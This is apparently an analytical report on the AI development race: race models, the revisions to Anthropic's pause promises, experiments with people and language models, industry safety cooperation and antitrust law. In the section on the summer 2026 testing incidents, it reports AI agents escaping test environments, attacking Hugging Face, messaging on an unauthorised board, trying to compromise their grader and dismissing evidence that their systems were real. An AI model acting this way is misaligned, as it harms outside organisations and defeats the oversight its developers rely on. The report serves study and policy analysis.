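Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about voluntary restraint, mainly because firms in their game can react to each other over time. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the expectation of that response can be enough to prevent cheating. Gan's labs choose one level of research and keep it throughout, so they can't respond when a rival breaks its word. Real companies can change course, so Gan's result is too pessimistic if they can also see what their rivals are doing, and probably about right if they can't.

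### Safety audits, open publication and the number of labs

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from getting ahead. He considers a scenario in which audits lead every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because the labs also raise capability research to 75% of their computing power. They do this because, with more safety research done, an extra month of delay removes less danger, while the gain from speed is unchanged. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would lower the chance to about 4%.

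A fall of 21 points would still be a large benefit, so this is a weak argument against audits. Gan also doesn't model the audits or what companies might learn about each other from them. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results. If audits did show rivals that a company was keeping a promise, they could also support an agreement on speed.

Publishing capability research would have a stronger effect. If every lab released its findings immediately, the labs would no longer compete for the lead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger. Each lab would therefore take into account all the risk it added. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it.

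In practice, a lab that published a few months late would keep a head start for those months, and labs would be tempted to keep some work private. Gan adds that foreign rivals could also use the findings. His result covers only the danger of AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended, so it leaves out criminals who might misuse published work. The case for publishing safety research is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing everything.

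Gan's hurdle also rises with the number of labs, from 5% a month with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) reached a related result, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifted resources toward speed. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. The agreement between these different setups makes the result more credible, but the result is a poor argument for merging the labs, since neither setup includes the harm a monopoly could do. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

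Gan's numbers are illustrative. He took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, which means he assumed much of the contest's importance from the start. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, down from 65%. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest of any strength would make labs settle on spending half their computing power on research. Surveys he cites put AI researchers' median estimates at 5 to 10%, although those don't assume development at full speed. The finding that one lab's restraint achieves less than a shared rule seems much more reliable than the difference between 18 and 69 months.

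### Secret progress

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn about a rival's progress only after a delay, as when a company uses a model internally for months before release. A firm could then speed up in secret and build a lead, which it would keep even after its rival found out and began to race.

An agreement can withstand longer secrecy when the hazard is higher. In the worked example, with a constant hazard of 0.10, the formula implies that pacing can last if firms discover each other's progress within about four years. At 0.06, the limit is about eight months. When pacing is only slightly better than racing, a short secret lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff of 0.15, pacing can last however long discovery takes.

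In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities often increased the danger. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because their firms keep adjusting their speed, so information about a rival lets them notice a broken promise and respond. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and have no agreement to protect. Openness should therefore help when companies have agreed to hold back and have time to react to cheating. Without an agreement, or when one company is about to gain a decisive lead, Armstrong's result is the better guide.

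An outside evaluator could confirm to a company's rivals that it had kept to an agreed pace without revealing the dangerous information, which is how capable its newest model is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators in companies, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, to reveal internal progress sooner. But the evaluators need enough access to notice a secret training run. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

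Someone also has to penalize cheating. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty is that the rival starts racing too, which can be enough to deter both firms from cheating. But a renewed race would endanger the public as well as the firm that cheated. A company might reasonably hesitate to restart one over a small violation, and its rivals might expect to get away with small violations as a result.

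### Anthropic's first steps

Anthropic has since slowed some of its work without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced several smaller measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Earlier in the fall, OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours.

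These delays are evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up time for safety even when its rivals haven't promised to do the same. They are weaker evidence of cooperation, because neither company is known to have slowed down in response to the other. Rivals also can't verify Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original training date. Anthropic did disclose the delay in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so it probably did postpone something. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what counts.

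Amodei doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he also wants authorities to be able to stop a company from training or deploying a model that doesn't meet the safety standards for its capability level. With a legal waiting period, companies wouldn't have to worry about going first, since all of them would have to wait. It would still need inspectors who could tell whether a company was using its newest model to build the next one.

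## Does competition reduce care in practice?

The race models assume that competitors follow their incentives, but people may behave differently. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han also co-wrote the earlier simulation of when to regulate a race, and the Future of Life Institute helped fund the new work.

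### People in a simplified race

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The software matched participants in anonymous pairs, with each person playing a company competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step and earned 1 point against a Safe rival or 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival or 2 against an Unsafe one. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. When it ended, the player whose company had moved furthest won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they tied.

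Choosing Unsafe put players at risk of a setback only if they won or tied, and a setback wiped out everything they had earned in the race. For those who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. It was proportionally lower for those who had chosen Unsafe less often. Participants got £2 for taking part and another £2 for every 100 points.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length of a race, if neither player ever changed their choice.

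| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a 10% risk, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At the higher risks, players do better by matching their rival's choice, so they have a reason to do whatever they expect their rival to do.

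Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose it about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which they added later, chose it 64% of the time. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in how often the two groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

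Participants responded surprisingly little to the level of risk. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 7 points each, when they could have had 59. But the 52-point difference was worth only about £1, so some participants may not have thought hard about it.

The rival's behavior mattered more. When players had just chosen Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%. In Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. The first estimate may be higher because some pairs contained two people who liked choosing Unsafe.

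The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant without the player's first-round choice in the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

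Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked risky gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalyzed the data and found almost no correlation (−0.015) between participants' attitude to risk and how often they chose Unsafe. They did find that attitude to risk was related to the pattern of play, such as when participants switched between Safe and Unsafe.

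The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of whether competition reduces care. Domingos and Han varied the risk, but every participant had a rival. Someone playing alone might have chosen Unsafe just as often, since it earned more in every round. The results are evidence about how people react to a rival's moves, but they can't show how careful those people would have been without one.

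### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game. Each model played 30 two-player races against itself. The table compares six of them with the human participants. The seventh, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose Unsafe about as often as the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | What best predicted the next choice |
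|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing in particular |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

An average can hide very different behavior. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is more sensible, given the payoffs, than what the human players did. People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort all the races into common patterns and found eleven. The human participants showed all eleven, while the two Claude models fell almost entirely into two.

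The models' behavior also depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was very cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the least cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make decisions like these, the agents' instructions about risk could matter more than how close the companies' rivals are.

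In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Race theory generally predicts that adding competitors increases risk-taking, but neither model showed a steady rise. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this isn't a clean test of the theory.

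It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The larger models may do much better, but a model that picks Safe without following the arithmetic isn't weighing safety against speed in any useful sense.

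### From players to companies

Both studies leave out most of what makes a company's decision hard. The human players were strangers who met once, couldn't talk, and had two minutes for each choice. Companies deal with one another for years, and they have employees, customers and regulators who may object.

The game also makes it safe to lose. In the 90% group, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could do well by starting with Safe and then copying the rival. That player would finish just behind, avoid the risk of a setback and expect about 17 points, while two players who always chose Unsafe would expect 7 each. In a real race, a company that came second would not be protected if the winner's AI caused a catastrophe.

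Still, the human results make it more believable that, as race theory holds, carelessness can spread between competitors who have no special taste for risk, because each reacts to what the other just did. The same habit could spread caution, since players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival did. AI companies have written this kind of matching into their safety policies.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

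Anthropic (2023) made an unusually clear promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it has rewritten that promise several times.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How rivals affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safety procedures fall behind its ability to build more capable models | Their dangerous models are no excuse |
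| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training becomes as capable as one that needs stricter security, until that security is ready | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | In two situations that involve a "highly capable" model | Both situations depend on what rivals have built or how safe it is |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in others | The same |

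In 2023, Anthropic said it was ruling out comparisons with other companies to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". A footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 policy made an exception, which applied only if a rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

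Version 3.0 made rivals' conduct central to Anthropic's policy, where previously it had been covered in a footnote. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and that Anthropic's own precautions are worse.

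Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Race theory predicts the most pressure to cut safety in this situation, which may well be the most likely one. Both promises also require good evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether either promise applies.

The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an unstated excuse. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it has to explain in a public report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also consider pausing in other situations, which leaves room for caution but is much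 weaker than a promise to pause.

Anthropic has also changed the definition of its threshold for automated research, most recently on July 8, 2026. Under the latest wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. This is reasonable, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach. METR later thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week after this change had already crossed its early warning threshold.

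### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. OpenAI did so through the 2025 clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. One of the institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its own.

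The evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta retreated is a reviewer's judgment, which is weaker evidence than the successive texts of Anthropic's policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are deeply worried about advanced AI. They may be quicker to see a retreat, but they may also read the details more closely.

The same companies improved their frameworks in other ways. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation and to models that pursue unintended goals, and Meta described possible threats in more detail. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's ranking. A framework can therefore cover more risks while committing the company to do less when one of them appears.

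Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulators getting involved. OpenAI's clause implies much the same, because it makes the company's precautions depend on what its competitors do.

One reviewer objected that this reasoning applies to every developer. If each one may relax its rules when the others are lax, a single careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

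### Time for testing

Competition could also reduce care by leaving less time for tests. In October 2024, Anthropic began allowing itself six months of improving a model before a new full assessment, up from three. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The longer interval could produce better tests, but it also allows a model to change more before anyone checks it fully.

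Some tests now take too long to affect a release. According to Anthropic (2026), its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it graded had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the AI. OpenAI disclosed that staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

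Rapid progress would make slow tests go out of date even if only one company were building AI. But a company without rivals could more easily hold a model back for six months to wait for the laboratory results. Competition therefore probably explains some of the lack of testing, although none of these companies has said it skipped a trial because a rival was about to launch.

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some training for safety reasons in the fall of 2026, so competition doesn't rule out every delay. But those delays lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would wait a year to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

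A company's commercial reason to hold back a model also depends on the model's fault. Customers wouldn't want to use a model that deceived them, so the company would have a commercial reason to hold it back. It would have much less commercial reason to hold back a model that worked well but slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the promises to pause were mainly meant for models like that.

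### Competition or something else?

Anthropic told Business Insider that its February decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its own announcement, the company gave a longer explanation, saying that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate was against regulation, and that no company could easily meet the strictest requirements alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers blaming competitive pressure an oversimplification but not a mistake.

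Better knowledge of the risks explains some of the earlier changes. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself as an automatic reason for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that abilities at that level weren't dangerous enough to require them. In May 2025, it decided that its next level of security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to a model. It argued that the main dangers at that level didn't depend on such a person stealing the model. This change is harder to judge because Anthropic made it in the same month it first used those safeguards. It may have learned that the protection was unnecessary or found that it couldn't provide it in time.

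What Anthropic learned about the risks is a poor explanation for why it dropped its promise to pause. The company said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, not that the risks were lower than it had feared, and in the unclear cases it had applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Uncertainty about thresholds is a good reason to write clearer ones or pay for better tests. The uncertainty also makes other companies and governments harder to persuade to act, but that matters only if Anthropic needs them to act too.

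Some of the early promises may also have been impossible to keep. Anthropic had met an earlier, less demanding standard on its own and at reasonable cost, but it cites a report by the research organization RAND which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments is "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause indefinitely. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

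Even so, an indefinite pause would do much less harm to a company with no rivals, which could wait for security to improve and still be in the lead afterwards. If it had rivals, the same pause could force it out of building frontier models. The difficulty of the requirements and the pressure of competition therefore overlap as explanations, because competition is a large part of what made the old promise so hard to keep.

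The effect of government pressure is harder to assess. Anthropic complains that US policy has moved toward competitiveness and growth and that federal action on safety has been slow, which explains why it couldn't count on a law to restrain its rivals. State and European laws, however, now require companies to publish safety frameworks, and a company might promise less in case a regulator enforces its promises. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate documents, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

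Neither the new policy nor the announcement mentions investors. That is weak evidence that investors had no influence, since a company is unlikely to cite investor pressure publicly. Investors care about whether a company can keep up with its rivals, so any pressure from them would probably have made competition matter more.

An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The footnote of May 2025 supports this. But many people took the original promise to be firm, and the author accepts that it was easy to get that impression. Some critics now give little weight to any lab's safety commitments, according to Mowshowitz. This loss of trust is harmful even if Anthropic had every right to change its mind,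 because companies that don't believe one another's promises have more reason to race.

Competition has sometimes pushed standards up. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies later added filters like its own against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the timing is consistent with its claim. A Future of Life Institute reviewer thinks that Anthropic's retreat in 2026 has since weakened frameworks across the industry. Companies seem to copy one another's precautions most readily when the burden is small, and a long pause is the most burdensome precaution.

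Anthropic's new policy could eventually provide a better test of how much competition matters. The company has promised that if it builds a highly capable model and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it will delay until the risk is contained. If it went ahead anyway, it could no longer give competition as the reason.

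## How far do developers cooperate on safety?

AI companies were cooperating on safety long before any of them proposed slowing down together. They mostly exchange information, and each company decides what to pass on. They publish research, share guidance and, since 2025, have also exchanged confidential warnings about attacks and dangerous capabilities.

### The main arrangements

The Partnership on AI is the oldest industry body of this kind. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a non-profit in 2016, and universities, charities and media organizations joined later. Members work together on guidance on topics such as AI-generated images and the release of large models. The Partnership publishes this guidance for anyone to use, but members don't have to follow it. The broad membership lets companies hear from people outside the industry, but few companies would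 want to describe an unrepaired flaw in their own model to such a large group.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead is more ambitious. The company's charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival building artificial general intelligence within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival was careful enough and shared its values, and the charter leaves the form of the help to later agreements. If two companies made this promise but considered each other reckless, neither would have to help.

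Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn a task from people's judgments about which of two short video clips looked better. The team wanted AI to do what people intend. Companies later used versions of the method to turn language models into popular chatbots. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations jointly warned that developers could lose the ability to catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, were the lead authors. Any developer can read these papers, but they contain only what the companies are willing to publish.

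The Frontier Model Forum handles more sensitive information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Members may use this information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including designing tests, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents.

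The agreement leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. The Forum plans to pilot information sharing with other frontier companies. The agreement also doesn't cover companies' release dates or training plans, which rivals could use to compete or collude.

The results are hard to judge from outside. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security flaws, improved safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The Forum credits this with real improvements at member companies, but it doesn't count the exchanges or name the contributors. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't see how anyone would enforce it. They also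 can't tell whether members share their most worrying discoveries or only those they lose nothing by sharing.

One known use of the Forum also protects its members' income. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission. US officials estimate that this costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. It is also a safety concern, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies would have had good reason to cooperate on this even if they cared nothing about safety, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share a warning that embarrassed them.

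### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on the same day in August. The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

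*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. Anthropic tested whether the models flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves, reported wrongdoing to outsiders or could undermine safety tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, the tests raised concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

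OpenAI's best-known result came from a difficult test of how often models make up facts when they can't browse the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. Which is better depends on the user, since a model that refuses most questions avoids errors but isn't much help. VentureBeat reports that both companies also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models.

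The two companies did not intend a head-to-head comparison, and the results do not support one. Each company chose its own tests, which it had probably used while developing its own models. The simulated situations may also have looked artificial to the models. The findings also came late, after OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025).

Still, a rival is a useful tester because it has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. The simultaneous publication may have weakened that incentive, since each company knew the other was about to report on its models. But it also made the exercise fair enough for both to accept, because each took a similar risk.

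METR's pilot in early 2026 resembled this exercise but used an intermediary, so none of the four companies had to show its internal models to a rival. Swapping only public models can miss the most dangerous behavior. In the Hugging Face attack a few months later, about 95% of OpenAI's agents ran on an internal research model.

### The testing incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from four developers had entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's case was the largest. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from a test environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and they tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused part of its training and its work on the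 next Astra model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. The models believed they were in a simulation because their instructions said so, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe the cases at Meta and Google.

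| Developer | When it happened | How it came to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About May to July | OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face | July |
| Anthropic | By July 30 for the first disclosure, by September 9 for the last | Outside evaluators caught the earlier cases, and Anthropic disclosed all four | July 30 to September 9 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, in British tests | By early August | Britain's AI Security Institute reported it | Early August |
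| Meta | By August | Meta confirmed it | August |
| Google | By September | Google confirmed it | September |

Most dates in the second column show only the latest a case could have occurred. A company may disclose a breach months after it happens, so these cases may not have occurred in the order they became public.

### Could an earlier warning have helped?

OpenAI hadn't noticed the two months of hacking that reportedly preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so it couldn't have warned anyone. An agreement to share information wouldn't have helped without better monitoring.

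Anthropic's cases look easier to prevent. A short warning to check that test environments were really cut off from the internet might have been enough, and it would have revealed almost nothing about anyone's models. The disclosure dates don't show whether such a warning could have come in time, because they don't establish when the breaches happened or when another developer first knew of a similar one.

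Google's case raises the same problem. If its model broke out after July, the news about OpenAI was already public and wasn't enough to prevent the breakout, which would suggest that developers needed specific instructions more than general awareness of the danger. If it broke out earlier, Google either hadn't noticed or hadn't told the public, which would be a better argument for sharing information promptly.

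All four companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so they already had a confidential way to warn one another. Its agreement covers cyberattack capabilities and models' ability to act on their own, but doesn't clearly cover a mistake in setting up a test. In May 2026 the Forum argued that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. The three texts that *FMF Information Sharing* lists all date from before July, so they can't show whether members used the agreement that summer.

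The companies also may not have had a legal duty to share what they had learned. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI told European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that European rules don't require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry. GovAI wants reporting rules to ensure that developers share them.

In August, more than 120 organizations in an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a wider voluntary scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, experts would analyze them together, and no single company could control the findings. The proposal also calls for telling affected organizations promptly. The Forum's agreement restricts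 sharing to members, so it does not provide for such notice to a company like Hugging Face.

Jacob Krell, a security specialist who supports SAFE, argues that the existing system for reporting software flaws doesn't suit AI agents. The maker of ordinary software can patch a flaw once someone finds it, but there may be nothing to patch when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent's failed attempts to break out never make the news. But companies may be less candid with 120 organizations than with five, so a large exchange may work best for general lessons, with sensitive details going to a smaller group.

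### What competition law allows

American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals. Courts condemn some outright, such as agreements to fix prices. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", which means examining its effects on competition. Cooperation on safety can range from exchanging a technical warning to agreeing to build less, and the legal risk varies accordingly.

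| Type of cooperation | Example | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical warnings | Telling rivals about a new jailbreak | Low |
| Joint tests or standards | Agreeing on how to test for biological risk | Usually manageable, but higher if the standard shuts out competitors |
| Sharing business plans | Telling rivals when a model will launch | High, because it helps companies coordinate |
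| Agreeing to limit output | All delaying their next models by three months | Highest, even if the purpose is safety |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, announced that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but not for agreements about how fast to develop. Any company may slow down on its own, but an agreement with its rivals to do so could look like a cartel, because customers would wait longer for better products and the companies would feel less pressure to lower prices.

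A good motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In a 1978 case, a professional society for engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the legal test is the effect on competition, and the society was claiming that competition was harmful. Supporters of a slowdown agreement would face a similar objection, since they would have to argue that competition makes AI dangerous. The race models support that argument, but courts may refuse to consider it.

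OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about whether they need new law to cooperate. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a narrow waiver. The difference is partly explained by what each was discussing, since Lehane was talking about coordinating on safety, whereas Amodei had also proposed a joint limit on the speed of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

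Current and former enforcers have mostly been skeptical of an antitrust exemption for safety collaboration. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety collaboration doesn't need one because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a concern. The department can also issue a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked about safety cooperation opposed an exemption but welcomed this kind of guidance.

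However, guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says the complaint relies on the essay and on other executives' public support for it. Public statements of support seem to be weak evidence of a secret agreement, and the companies have kept releasing models since. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend, and it gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives against discussing the pace of development with rivals at all.

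### A bill with two exemptions

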